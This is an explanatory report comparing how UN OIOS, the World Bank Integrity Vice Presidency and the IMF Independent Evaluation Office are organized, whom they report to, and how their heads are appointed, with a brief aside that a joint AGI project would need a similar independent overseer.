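# Oversight Offices of International Organizations: UN OIOS, the World Bank Integrity Vice Presidency and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office

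## The three offices and the organizations they watch

Member states control the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) through governing bodies, which are the General Assembly at the UN and an Executive Board at both the Bank and the IMF. Management runs each organization from day to day. It consists of the chief executive (the UN Secretary-General, the Bank's President or the IMF's Managing Director) and senior officials. Each organization also has an oversight office, which audits, investigates or evaluates the organization's own work and staff. These offices are the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) and the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO).

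Such offices exist because an organization's owners cannot see most of what happens inside it. Delegates in New York or Washington depend largely on what management tells them, and much of the work happens thousands of miles away. OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) describes cases that delegates would not have discovered unaided. In one, $179,386.37 was missing from a cashier's vault, and OIOS found that the staff member responsible had not carried out routine cash counts. In the peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 57 staff members were suspected over 1,413 irregular medical insurance claims, and three medical providers had colluded with staff to fabricate claims.

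Management is better placed to find such things but may not want to, since bad news reflects on the people in charge. So the states want someone who works inside the organization, with access to its files and staff, but who can choose a subject, investigate it and report on it without management's permission. This freedom is called operational independence. States that founded a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would need the same kind of overseer.

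### Audit, investigation and evaluation

Internal audit means checking whether an organization's controls, spending and risk management work as they should. An auditor starts by examining a system and need not suspect anyone of wrongdoing. For example, when OIOS audited residential security measures in Ethiopia, it estimated that the UN had overpaid 19 staff members of its office to the African Union by $62,231 because the office had not properly followed the guidelines.

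An investigation starts from an allegation and is meant to establish whether a named person or firm broke the rules. In one case that OIOS closed in 2025, a staff member had submitted inflated education grant claims without proof of payment and received $316,070 that was not due. Most complaints do not lead to an investigation. OIOS handled 846 reports of alleged misconduct in peacekeeping that year and assigned 316 of them for investigation. It referred or redirected 292 to other offices and organizations, classed 198 as information only and was still reviewing 40.

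Evaluation means judging whether a policy or programme achieved its purpose. OIOS evaluated the UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus and concluded that its main methods (monitoring the buffer zone, liaison, contact with local authorities) suited its mandate, and that the force had helped calm tensions. The evaluation involved no accusation of wrongdoing, and evaluations can be entirely favourable. OIOS also carries out inspections, which the UN's planners conceived in 1994 as ad hoc reviews of a single programme or unit to identify problems quickly.

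Two other bodies often come up alongside these offices, the external auditor and, at the UN, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ). An external auditor is an outside body that examines an organization's accounts and reports to its governing body. The Board of Auditors does this for the UN. The ACABQ reviews financial matters for the General Assembly. It received, for example, the Board's report on peacekeeping operations for the year to June 2024.

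An audit committee is a small group of board members or outside experts that supervises auditors on behalf of the governing body. The World Bank's is a committee of its Executive Board. The UN's is the five-member Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which advises the General Assembly on the effectiveness and efficiency of OIOS's work. For example, OIOS planned not to audit some areas in 2026 because the UN80 reforms, a programme of cuts and restructuring, were about to reorganize them. It wanted to give those units room to carry out the changes, and planned to resume auditing them in 2027. In *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026), the Committee answered that a reorganization can itself create new risks, and recommended that OIOS watch the areas closely and consider whether its audit plan needed adjusting.

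### The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services

The General Assembly created OIOS through resolution 48/218 B of 29 July 1994, under pressure from the United States. OIOS took over the work of a smaller office, the Office for Inspections and Investigations, which had 99 posts according to the United Nations' *Programme budget implications of the draft resolution* (1994). OIOS has three divisions: internal audit, inspection and evaluation, and investigations. According to OIOS's *Who we are*, it covers the Secretariat in New York, Geneva, Nairobi and Vienna, five regional commissions, the peacekeeping and political missions, and several separately administered bodies, including the UN refugee agency and the staff pension fund.

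OIOS is a fairly large office, though it is shrinking. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025) put the office's resources for 2025 at $72.8 million and 292 posts, and the original request for 2026 at $75.8 million with the same number of posts. About a third of that request came from the UN's regular budget, close to half from other contributions that the UN assesses on its members, chiefly for peacekeeping, and a fifth from extrabudgetary money.

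An addendum to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025) sets out a UN80 proposal to cut 41 of the 264 posts funded by the regular budget and the peacekeeping support account, or 15.5 per cent. Internal audit would lose 21 posts, investigations 13, evaluation 5 and central management and support 2. Two posts for a new mission in Haiti have since raised the number funded by the peacekeeping account to 129, with a proposed budget of $30.3 million for the year from July 2026. With the 96 regular-budget posts that would remain under the proposal, the total would be 225, plus the 46 extrabudgetary posts in the original request. UNEG, the UN's network of evaluation units, reported that OIOS had 325 staff and a budget of around $61 million in 2023, although staff and post counts may differ.

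Meanwhile, OIOS took in a record 2,051 investigation cases in 2025, up from 1,765 in 2023. Of the 487 reports it issued on peace operations in 2025, 421 came from investigations, 56 from audits and 10 from evaluations. Report counts are a poor guide to effort, though, because before the cuts the regular budget and the peacekeeping account together paid for more posts in audit (113) than in investigations (97).

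### The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency

According to the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency*, INT investigates allegations of fraud and corruption in Bank-financed projects, including allegations against vendors and the Bank's own staff, and pursues sanctions. It also works to prevent fraud and corruption and helps sanctioned companies set up compliance programmes.

The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) began in April 2001 as the Department of Institutional Integrity. In 2007 an independent panel under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the department. INT's first Vice President started in the Bank's 2008 financial year. In September 2008 the Bank added an Independent Advisory Board, which advises the President and the Audit Committee on INT's performance and is supposed to help protect INT's independence.

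INT's two kinds of case follow different procedures. INT can invoke the Bank's rights to inspect and audit the firms, organizations and individuals that work on its projects. If INT concludes that a firm committed fraud, the Office of Suspension and Debarment and the Sanctions Board decide on the penalty. Debarment excludes a firm from Bank-financed contracts, and four other development banks can also enforce it under an agreement among the five. In its 2010 financial year, the Bank debarred 45 firms, individuals and non-governmental organizations, and INT's caseload covered 84 countries and 260 projects. Cases against Bank staff fall under Staff Rule 8.01, which governs both the investigation and the disciplinary decision.

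INT's present size is harder to establish. Its introductory page gives neither a headcount nor a budget. The list of annual reports on the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency* site gives one budget figure, $10 million, but it dates from the department's early years and is much too old to compare with OIOS's current budget. At that time, INT had handled more than 1,300 cases and had over 300 open, and the Bank described itself as by far the leader among international institutions in money committed to fighting fraud and corruption.

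### The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office

The IMF set up the IEO in 2001 to evaluate the Fund's policies and activities. Its three purposes are to support the Executive Board's oversight, help the Fund learn from experience, and strengthen the Fund's credibility with outsiders. Its terms of reference give it no power to investigate individuals. According to its *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), the office studies a chosen policy, theme or process at length rather than reviewing the Fund's lending country by country. Over the past decade, an evaluation has taken about 23 months and produced, on average, nine background papers and an overview of some 28,000 words. The office now aims for closer to 18 months.

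Its study of the exceptional access policy shows the sort of thing that comes out. Exceptional access is lending to a country above the Fund's normal limits, and since 2002 the IMF has had criteria for when to allow it. A team of eight at the IEO examined 38 such loan arrangements, up to mid-2023. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) summarizes the result: the policy was better than the case-by-case approach before it, but it had not consistently held these large loans to a higher standard than ordinary ones, and only about a third of the programmes counted as successful. The Executive Board discussed the evaluation in December 2024 and broadly supported its five recommendations. Since then the office has completed an evaluation of the Fund's advice on fiscal policy, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026) announced two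 more, on monetary policy advice and on political economy in the Fund's work. (The IMFC, or International Monetary and Financial Committee, is the committee of ministers and central bank governors that advises the IMF.)

The IEO describes itself as small relative to its peers in staff, budget and output, and says this allows each report to be more thorough and get more attention. Its annual reports cover its budget and staffing. Most of its full-time personnel come from outside the Fund. Its budget is separate from the Fund's and has stayed flat in real terms since 2010. The IMF as a whole spent $1,790 million on administration, before receipts, in its 2026 financial year.

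### The rules side by side

The table below sets out the formal position of each office. A reporting line determines whom an office answers to and gives its findings to. A non-renewable term is a fixed period after which the head cannot be reappointed. Removal for cause means the head can be dismissed only for a stated reason, such as misconduct or incapacity. Member-state approval means the governing body must consent before an appointment takes effect.

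The 1994 resolution sets the appointment rules for OIOS, and the UN General Assembly (2025) reaffirmed the five-year term in April 2025. The rules for the IEO come from the IMF's terms of reference for the office and for its Director. The entries for INT are based on the World Bank's own description of the office and on the policy documents collected under the Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency*.

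| | OIOS (UN) | INT (World Bank) | IEO (IMF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Internal audit, inspection and evaluation, investigation, monitoring | Investigation of fraud and corruption in Bank-financed projects, including by vendors and staff; prevention and compliance work | Evaluation of IMF policies, activities, themes and processes |
| Who appoints the head | The Secretary-General, after consulting member states | **No rule on INT's public pages** | The Executive Board |
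| Whose approval is needed | The General Assembly's | **No rule on INT's public pages** | Nobody's beyond the Board's own decision |
| Term | Five years, non-renewable | **No rule on INT's public pages** | Six years, non-renewable; in exceptional circumstances the Board may add up to one year |
| Removal | By the Secretary-General, only for cause and with the Assembly's approval | **No rule on INT's public pages** | By the Board, at any time; the terms of reference require no cause |
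| Reporting line | To both the Secretary-General and the General Assembly | To the President, under the oversight of the Board's Audit Committee | To the Executive Board, with regular reports to the IMFC |
| Publication | Audit and evaluation reports go on the OIOS website, audits 30 days after issue | Under a disclosure policy that the Executive Directors approved in 2011 | Strong presumption of prompt publication, unless the Board decides otherwise in exceptional circumstances |

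Four of INT's seven cells in the table contain no rule. The Bank may well have internal rules or settled habits on these points, but an outsider cannot hold it to either. Anyone judging INT's independence therefore has to rely more on what has happened to the office and its heads than on any text.

The three offices do different jobs, so the table's comparison of their independence does not show which is most powerful. The IEO is largely independent of the Managing Director, since management has no say over who leads it, but it cannot open a case against anybody. It makes recommendations, and the Executive Board decides which to endorse. INT answers to the President, whose own staff it investigates, yet a case it brings can end a company's business with five development banks.

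OIOS has the broadest role of the three because it combines jobs that the Bank and the Fund divide among several units. It can start an audit or an investigation on its own initiative, but it cannot punish anyone. Under the 1994 resolution, it sends the results of an investigation and its recommendations to the Secretary-General, who decides whether to take disciplinary or legal action.

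## Deciding whom the office answers to

An oversight office in an international organization reports its findings to the chief executive, the governing body, or both. The chief executive can act on a finding at once, by disciplining a staff member or stopping a payment, but also runs the programmes under examination. The governing body has less reason to protect management, but as a committee of government representatives it moves slowly, and it may have approved whatever went wrong.

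OIOS answers to both the Secretary-General and the General Assembly. The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) answers to the Bank's President, under the supervision of a Board committee. The IEO answers to the IMF's Executive Board.

### OIOS: under the Secretary-General, with reports to the Assembly

In the draft resolution that the United Nations costed in July 1994, OIOS was to "exercise independence under the authority of the Secretary-General". It would be able to start and carry out its work without asking first, but the office itself would be under the Secretary-General. The draft cites Article 97 of the UN Charter, which makes the Secretary-General the chief administrative officer, and defines OIOS's purpose as helping the Secretary-General meet their own oversight responsibilities.

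There is a decent case for having the oversight office answer to the Secretary-General, who then cannot deny responsibility for waste and fraud. The Secretary-General can also give orders in response to the office's findings, which a delegate to the General Assembly cannot do.

An OIOS audit of residential security in Ethiopia found overpayments to 19 staff members. Under the 1994 terms, such a report goes first to the managers of the programme concerned, who can recover the money and correct the procedure. At least twice a year, OIOS tells the Secretary-General how far managers have carried out its recommendations, and the Secretary-General informs the Assembly of the action taken. OIOS also sends the Secretary-General its reports on the use of resources and the protection of assets. The Secretary-General must make these available to the Assembly unaltered and may add comments only as a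 separate text. The Board of Auditors and the Joint Inspection Unit, another UN oversight body, receive all final reports with those comments and can give the Assembly their own view.

A Secretary-General who dislikes an OIOS audit can argue with it in public but cannot rewrite it. This is a strong protection, and it takes almost no effort to include in a founding document.

OIOS's reporting line to the General Assembly has two weaknesses. First, the Secretary-General sets the procedures for approving recommendations and for settling disputes between OIOS and managers, and the duty to see recommendations carried out covers only the approved ones. A determined manager may therefore be able to block a recommendation, even if the report containing it still reaches the Assembly. Second, the results of investigations go to the Secretary-General, who decides what to do about them, and only reports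 about resources and assets are guaranteed to reach the Assembly. An investigation of misconduct in which no money went missing does not clearly qualify. This matters most when the suspect is the Secretary-General, a case that needs its own rules.

### How INT came to answer to the President

Before adopting this arrangement, the World Bank set up a small Investigations Unit in 1998, staffed mostly by former US prosecutors, and put it under an Oversight Committee of senior Bank officials. It then hired Dick Thornburgh, a former US Attorney General, to review the system. Thornburgh told a US Senate committee that none of the officials had experience of investigations and all were short of time (*Testimony of Dick Thornburgh*, 2004). Some were also responsible, directly or indirectly, for the parts of the Bank whose projects the unit was investigating. He saw no sign of improper pressure on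 the investigators but thought the opportunity for it was itself a problem.

In January 2000, Thornburgh and two colleagues recommended a new department that would report directly to the President and have "operational independence under the authority of the President". This is nearly identical to the UN's 1994 formula. They also wanted the Board to give the department a mandate, so that its authority would come from the governing body as well as the chief executive. The Bank accepted the restructuring, and the department that later became INT opened the following year.

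Having the investigators report to the President solved the problem Thornburgh had found, because the President was not in charge of any one region's loans. But the investigators were still not welcome everywhere in the Bank. When INT asked for a larger budget and more staff in 2003, some offices saw an instant bureaucracy with no natural limit to its growth. INT's staff felt overworked and thought the Bank was unwilling to confront corruption in large regions where it lent.

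### The quarrel with the lending staff

The Bank's operations staff design projects and negotiate loans with governments. Paul Volcker, whose panel later reviewed INT, had some sympathy for them. In a public talk transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *The World Bank at a Crossroads* (2007), he described people who had worked on a project for years before someone came in late and called it riddled with corruption. He also thought the Bank was still split between those who saw fighting corruption as part of its mission and those who wished the subject would go away. Until the mid-1990s, the Bank had treated corruption as a political matter outside its remit, and the word did not appear in its official reports.

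The quarrel grew much worse under Paul Wolfowitz, who became President in 2005 and made corruption a central issue. Bretton Woods Project's *What steps will the World Bank take to combat corruption?* (2007) describes a year of "bruising battles" between Wolfowitz and the Board over a new anti-corruption strategy. Suzanne Rich Folsom, the Wolfowitz appointee who headed INT at the time, had kept the title of Counselor to the President from an earlier post.

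Volcker was not sure what Folsom's title meant, but he was certain it caused confusion, since colleagues could not tell whether Folsom had direct access to the President on matters outside investigations. This was damaging because, during a fight between the President and the Board, an investigator who may be advising the President as well as reporting to him will look to many people like a participant.

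The case that brought on the crisis concerned health programmes in India. INT investigated them and found that at least some were fairly thoroughly corrupt. By Volcker's account, the Indian government then heard about it from the investigators, Wolfowitz, the Bank's country officer for India and probably that officer's superior. Each put their own slant on the findings and on what should follow. The British government had put more money into the projects than the Bank had, yet nobody at the Bank told it about the investigation while it was under way.

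INT's report reached the President, the top of its reporting line, but nobody at the Bank was responsible for deciding what happened next. Reporting directly to the head of an organization is of limited use if there is no procedure for handling the reports.

### The Volcker Panel

In early 2007 the Bank appointed an independent panel to review INT. Paul Volcker learned from a newspaper that he was its chairman. The Executive Board suggested other members, including Sir John Vereker of Britain, a country that had resisted what it saw as the excesses of the Bank's anti-corruption drive. Volcker added John Githongo, a Kenyan anti-corruption campaigner, and Ben Heineman, the former general counsel of General Electric. Because the panel was not made up of INT's allies, its support for INT's independence carries some weight.

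The Panel's six members reported in September 2007, after Robert Zoellick had replaced Wolfowitz. They thought well of the investigators. Volcker recalled that even INT's critics had no complaint about how it conducted a given investigation, only about how it dealt with everyone else. McIntosh (2007), in *Volcker Report Urges More Transparency at World Bank*, quotes the Panel's finding that INT "at times acts in excessive secrecy". For example, it would not show colleagues its operating manuals, even the parts that could not have compromised a case. The Panel also found that the Bank had in some cases kept the results of investigations from members of its own Board, funding partners and borrowing governments.

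The Panel criticized the rest of the Bank just as harshly, seeing continuing resistance to INT among important parts of the staff and some of the leadership. The Center for Global Development's *Washington Post Editorial Gets it Wrong on the Volcker Report on Corruption* (2007) objected to treating resistance to INT as reluctance to fight corruption. On this view, staff took corruption seriously but knew that zero tolerance can mean giving up other benefits. A health project in India may save children's lives and still involve patronage appointments that nobody can trace, and staff feared that Folsom refused to admit the tradeoff. Bank-financed investment is also less than 1 per cent of spending in most borrowing countries, so guarding it closely may only shift theft to other spending.

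This is a reasonable argument about how strict the Bank should be, but a weaker one about INT's independence, because management should weigh a project's benefits against its corruption only after INT has done its job of supplying the facts.

Some also doubted the review itself. The Financial Express' *Serious problems found at World Bank* reports that current and former officials complained that Volcker had not consulted widely enough, though they found the recommendations largely balanced. The Government Accountability Project, a US group that defends whistleblowers, questioned Volcker's impartiality and ran a parallel review. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's anti-corruption "charade"* (2010) reports that the group later alleged, based on accounts published by the Bank's administrative tribunal, that INT's head had learned which of her staff spoke to reviewers and what they said. This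 is an allegation from a group that had been a critic from the start. But if it is right, some of INT's staff may have been less frank than the Panel supposed, and the Panel's favourable view of the department's inner workings should carry less weight.

The two reviews made similar structural recommendations. The Government Accountability Project also wanted INT's head to give up the counselor role and wanted regular internal audits of INT.

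### Why the Panel kept the line to the President

*Independent Panel Review of The World Bank Group* (Volcker, Gaviria and colleagues, 2007) recommended that INT continue to report directly to the President and that its head become a Vice President and drop the counselor title. It also recommended that the Board's Audit Committee continue to oversee INT and help ensure that INT contributed to the Bank's wider anti-corruption strategy. The Panel proposed a small outside board and wanted the Bank to move staff misconduct investigations out of INT unless they involved significant fraud or corruption.

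The change of rank was meant to give the head of the office some of the standing with senior managers that the counselor title had provided poorly. The managers who run the lending can brush off an office director, who ranks a level or two below them, but a Vice President can talk to them as an equal without a special relationship with the President.

Volcker said INT should keep reporting to the Bank's president because that was the existing arrangement and the typical one for investigating bodies. The rest of the talk suggests better reasons. Volcker observed that Executive Directors are supposed to manage the Bank, but they are officials of their governments and probably owe their first loyalty to them. A director may well become defensive when reading a report that criticizes a country in the director's own constituency. If INT had answered to the Board alone, its reports on corrupt projects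 would have gone first to a group that included representatives of the governments concerned.

The work that follows an INT investigation is also mostly executive. Someone must talk to the borrowing government, change or halt the lending, punish staff where necessary and pass on the lessons. The Panel wanted the managing director responsible for the country to take charge of this work and answer to the President for it. In the India case, this would have given the Indian government one person to deal with. Volcker called the recommendation one of the two most important, and found it almost ridiculous that anyone had to make it. The other was that INT needed people whose job was to work with the rest of the Bank.

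None of this removes the original objection that the President can pressure an office that reports to the President. In response, the Panel proposed keeping the reporting line and adding outsiders alongside it.

### The Independent Advisory Board

The Independent Review Panel (2007) wanted the outside experts to shield INT from "operational and political pressures" while making it more accountable to the President and the Board. These aims were compatible because INT's opponents had called it a rogue unit, and a group of respected outsiders could either confirm that complaint or end it. Volcker believed that if such a body had existed, it could have helped settle the disputes of the previous winter and spring.

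In January 2008 the World Bank announced that it would carry out the recommendations, including the advisory board and the higher rank (World Bank, 2008). In May, Zoellick named Leonard McCarthy, who had led South Africa's Directorate of Special Operations, as the first head of INT at the level of Vice President (World Bank, 2008). The Independent Advisory Board followed in September. By then the Bank had also decided to release redacted investigation reports, but not the action plans that set out its response to them (*World Bank Details Disclosure Plan for Fraud, Corruption Reports*, 2008).

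It is unclear what became of the advisory board. The World Bank's *Policy Documents* describes the board in the present tense as advising on INT's policies and performance. But the World Bank's *Terms of Reference of the Audit Committee*, approved in February 2026, gives the board no role, even in the sections on choosing INT's head and judging that person's performance. Neither document names a member of the board. It would be unwise to count the board as a working safeguard today. An advisory body has no budget to approve and no decision that must wait for it, so it can stop functioning without a vote.

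### INT's line today

INT's head still reports directly to the President on all of its core work. The World Bank's *Vice President of Integrity*, a vacancy notice for the post, adds that the managing director who serves as Chief Administrative Officer handles some administrative oversight. Cases against firms follow a separate route towards the Sanctions Board, so the President's reading of a case is not the one that matters to the firm. Management still decides matters involving the Bank's own staff and its relations with a borrowing country.

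The Audit Committee's role is mostly advisory. It receives regular activity reports from INT and reviews and advises on its work programme. It can also meet INT in closed session, with the committee's chair deciding who attends. These sessions may be its most useful power, because they let INT's head speak to directors without anyone from the President's office in the room. The committee's terms also include some details missing from INT's public pages. Under those terms, the committee takes part in selecting INT's head, though the President makes the choice, and the Bank must consult the committee before removing that person early.

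### The IEO and a Board that evaluates itself

The best argument for the IEO's arrangement is that an evaluation of the Fund's policies is largely an evaluation of management's work, so management should not be the one to receive it. The IEO also does not investigate individuals, so it has less need than INT of a chief executive who can act immediately.

The difficulty is that the Executive Board itself approves the Fund's lending. The IEO's critical study of exceptionally large loans therefore went to the body that had approved those loans, even if many of the directors had since changed.

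The difficulty was sharpest in 2008, when the IEO evaluated the Board itself. Bhatt notes that this was the first such evaluation in *Watchdog Releases Report on IMF Corporate governance*, an interview with the IEO's director, Tom Bernes. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2008) called on the Board to address the main gaps in the Fund's governance. It also directed some recommendations to a higher body, the Board of Governors, which represents every member country, usually through its finance minister or central bank governor.

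The Executive Board discussed the IEO's report on 21 May 2008, and the IEO released it a week later. The Board and the Managing Director then issued a joint statement calling many of the issues complex and interrelated and saying that the follow-up would need to involve the Board, management, the Fund's membership and other stakeholders (IMF 2008). The Board's dean set up a working group of Executive Directors. Over June and July, the group took stock of work already under way, bundled related recommendations and asked staff about legal and resource constraints. According to the IMF's *Report of the Executive Board Working Group* (2008), the group was to suggest how to organize the follow-up without prejudging any decision on the recommendations.

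The Board made a critical report public within days and assigned its own members to work on it, so this was not a cover-up. But the people being evaluated decided how to handle the evaluation, and two months of work went into arranging further discussion.

One argument for the IEO working closely with the Board is that directors are its main readers and will make more use of a report on a question they are about to decide. Supporting the Board's oversight is also one of the office's official purposes. The argument against is that an office that takes its subjects from the Board will tend to avoid the Board's own decisions, even if directors never forbid a subject and only request others.

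The two arguments can be reconciled because they concern different stages of the work. The IEO can time a report to suit the Board's calendar, and ask directors what they would find useful, without giving up the final say over its subjects or its conclusions. The final say needs protecting because, without it, an evaluation of large loans might never begin, and nobody outside would notice. That would be a much bigger waste than an evaluation of fiscal policy advice arriving a year late.

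Reporting to the board keeps management from burying a finding once a report is finished, but it doesn't stop the board from doing so. A recent example comes from the World Bank's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the Bank Group's private-sector lending. It found that the International Finance Corporation, the Group's private-sector arm, had broken its own policies in its microfinance investments in Cambodia. According to Bank Information Center's *BIC's Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability*, the Board overruled the finding, which freed the corporation's management from having to draw up an action plan, and the ombudsman's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned in response. The Bank Information Center is a campaign group and takes Ferretti's side, but the case shows the limits of reporting to the board even if the Board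 was right on the merits.

The Bank has nevertheless kept this model for complaints. In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) announced that it would merge its complaints bodies, including the ombudsman, into one mechanism that operates independently of management and reports directly to the Boards. The Bank's fraud investigators, however, answer to the President.

### The auditors' standard

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, the head of internal audit should answer to the board for the substance of the work. The head reports to management, usually the chief executive, on administrative matters such as office space, expenses and personnel. The board approves the audit plan and budget and authorizes the head's appointment and removal.

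The standards cover auditors, so of the three offices they clearly apply only to OIOS, through its audit division. They are still a reasonable basis for judging the other two.

OIOS meets the standards in part. The General Assembly must approve the appointment and any removal of the office's head, and it receives the office's reports unedited. But the founding terms define the office as an aid to the Secretary-General, which is closer to the opposite of what the standards call for. An assembly of 193 states is also poorly suited to supervising an audit office from week to week. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee exists partly to make up for this, but it can only advise.

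INT does worse. The Audit Committee's 2026 terms give the committee and the Board a smaller role in overseeing it than in overseeing Group Internal Audit, the Bank's separate internal audit office. For internal audit, the committee reviews the terms of reference, annual work programme and budget and recommends them to the Board for approval. For INT, it advises on the work programme, and the terms do not mention Board approval of the programme or budget. The committee also has an express duty to take part in evaluating the head of internal audit, while its corresponding duty for INT's head covers only selection and removal. Where the terms describe how the committee discusses performance, INT's head appears in square brackets, possibly because the drafters had not settled the point. Internal audit also falls short in one respect, since the President picks its head too, from a list that the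 committee forwards with its views.

There may be good reasons to keep the Board away from INT's individual cases, given what Volcker said about directors and their governments. Those reasons do not apply to the budget or the yearly programme, which the Board could approve without learning any suspect's name.

The IEO easily meets the parts of the auditors' standards that concern management. But the standards were written for organizations where the board supervises and management is audited, and at the IMF the Board takes many of the decisions that the IEO evaluates. An office in that position can meet the standards in full and still need protection from the body it reports to.

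## Appointing and removing the head of the office

A reporting line does little to protect an oversight office if someone the office scrutinizes can appoint or dismiss its head. At the UN, the Secretary-General and the General Assembly share the power to appoint and remove the head of OIOS. The IMF's Executive Board appoints the director of the IEO and can dismiss them. At the World Bank, the power to appoint and remove the head of the Integrity Vice Presidency belongs mainly to the President.

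### How the UN fills the post

The UN advertises the job of heading OIOS. In 2026 it took applications until 28 July through its online form for senior posts, according to the notice in *OIOS*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Shortlisted candidates go through an assessment, reference checks and background checks, which include screening on human rights and conflicts of interest.

Under the terms that the United Nations costed in 1994, the head must be an expert in accounting, auditing, financial analysis and investigations, management, law or public administration. The four people appointed since 2005 had all worked as auditors, although these terms would also admit people who have never run an audit. According to the United Nations, Heidi Mendoza of the Philippines, appointed in 2015, came from her country's national audit commission and had been external auditor for three UN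 agencies. Her successor in 2019, Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal, had run OIOS's internal audit division and then UNICEF's audit and investigations office (United Nations, *Ms. Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal*).

The Secretary-General must consult member states before nominating a head of the office. In practice this means consulting the chairs of the regional groups, the blocs of countries through which the UN shares out seats and posts. Ban Ki-moon consulted them before nominating Mendoza, as did António Guterres before nominating Ndiaye.

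The Assembly then receives a single name. In United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Offices of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2010), Ban's spokesman explained that the name goes to the Assembly's president in confidence. The formal nomination that year, United Nations' *Appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2010), was three paragraphs long. It repeated the appointment rules and gave the nominee's name, Carman Lapointe, with her country and dates of service, but included nothing about her career or the other candidates.

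A reporter at the briefing asked whether member states could request other names or find out why the other shortlisted candidates had failed. The spokesman for the Assembly's president replied that member states would address the matter "with their own independence and serenity".

The Assembly approves the nomination at a meeting of its full membership. In 2010 the chair read out the rules and the nomination and asked whether members wished to approve it. Nobody objected, so the chair declared the matter decided before inviting speeches.

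### The dispute over rotation in 2010

Both countries that spoke objected to Lapointe's nationality. The 1994 terms require the Secretary-General to have due regard for geographic rotation. As a general rule, nobody should succeed someone from the same country in a senior post, and no state or group of states should monopolize such posts.

The terms do not mention alternating between developed and developing countries, but many members believed this was the understanding. The first three heads of OIOS, from Germany, Singapore and Sweden, fitted that pattern, so under it the fourth should have come from a developing country. Lee (2010), in *At UN, As Ban Ki-moon Switches from S. African to Canadian*, reported that a South African auditor had been in line for the job until Ban told the regional groups on 23 July that he would appoint a Canadian. Lee relied on unnamed sources, so the auditor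 may not have been as close to the post as Lee reported.

Ban issued his formal note on 26 July. The next day the US ambassador welcomed the nomination and said she hoped the Assembly would act swiftly (Rice (2010), in *Statement by Ambassador Susan E. Rice*). The Assembly acted on 28 July.

At the UN General Assembly's *108th plenary meeting* (2010), Egypt, speaking for the African Group, complained about Lapointe's appointment as head of OIOS. It said that most African ambassadors had not yet returned from an African Union summit in Kampala, and that the group had expected more time for consultation. It also objected that three of the office's four heads would now have come from developed countries. The group had accepted the decision, but it expected the next two terms to go to developing countries, or compensation in other senior posts. Cuba had not opposed Lapointe either, but hoped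 that the appointment would not set a precedent.

The next two heads came from the Philippines in 2015 and Senegal in 2019. Under strict alternation, the 2015 head would also have come from a developing country, but the 2019 head would have come from a developed one, so the African Group seems to have got what it asked for. This does not prove there was a deal, since Guterres may simply have thought Ndiaye the best candidate.

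### Whether the Assembly's approval is a real check

No nominee since 2010 has faced a contested vote. The Assembly approved Lapointe without one, and Ndiaye as well, according to Trend's *UN General Assembly approves appointment of new head of UN internal oversight* (2019). The United Nations (2015) announced that the Assembly had approved Mendoza unanimously. There is less evidence about the 2005 appointment of Inga-Britt Ahlenius of Sweden, although Egypt mentioned no earlier contest when it reviewed the post's history in 2010.

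Any state can force a vote on an appointment, but two recent disputed nominees won easily. When Guterres nominated a new head of the UN Development Programme in 2025, Russia objected to the practice of giving that job to Westerners and demanded a recorded vote. The United Nations reported 172 votes in favour and none against, with Russia abstaining. In July 2026 Guterres proposed a second term for the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had made enemies by his willingness to challenge major powers. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Assembly rejected a Russian proposal to extend Türk's term only to the end of the year, then approved the second term by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions.

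The Assembly's approval of the OIOS head has been a formality, though the need for it may have had an effect earlier in the process. A Secretary-General who expects trouble can drop a candidate during the consultations, before any name reaches the Assembly, without outsiders ever knowing. But in the one dispute that became public, in July 2010, Egypt and Cuba argued about whose turn it was to hold the post. Ban was then in an open quarrel with Ahlenius, the outgoing head, which was an obvious reason to ask whether her successor, Lapointe, would stand up to him. Neither government raised this, and Egypt expressed confidence in both Lapointe and Ban.

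Late nominations further weaken the General Assembly's check on the appointment. In December 2009 the Assembly urged the Secretary-General to arrange the succession in good time. Ahlenius left in July 2010, the same month Lapointe was nominated, and Lapointe could not start until 13 September. Rejecting Lapointe would have left OIOS without a head for even longer. Lapointe's term ended on 12 September 2015, and Mendoza was not sworn in until 14 December, according to OIOS's *Under-Secretary-General Ms. Heidi Mendoza of the Philippines sworn in as Under-Secretary-General*. In 2019 the Assembly made its decision about a week after the Secretary-General's note, United Nations' *Appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2019), and Ndiaye's term began eight days later.

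The 1994 terms do not provide for an acting head when the post is vacant, so a late nomination can put a senior member of management in charge of the office that audits management. On one occasion, when consultations had taken a long time, the United Nations announced that the Legal Counsel, its most senior lawyer, would oversee OIOS temporarily.

A new organization could easily avoid most of these problems. Its founding document could require a nomination six months before the post becomes vacant and make a deputy from inside the oversight office the automatic acting head. It could also have the audit committee interview the shortlisted candidates and send the governing body its opinion of each. Governments would still care about nationality, but they would also have the committee's opinions to discuss.

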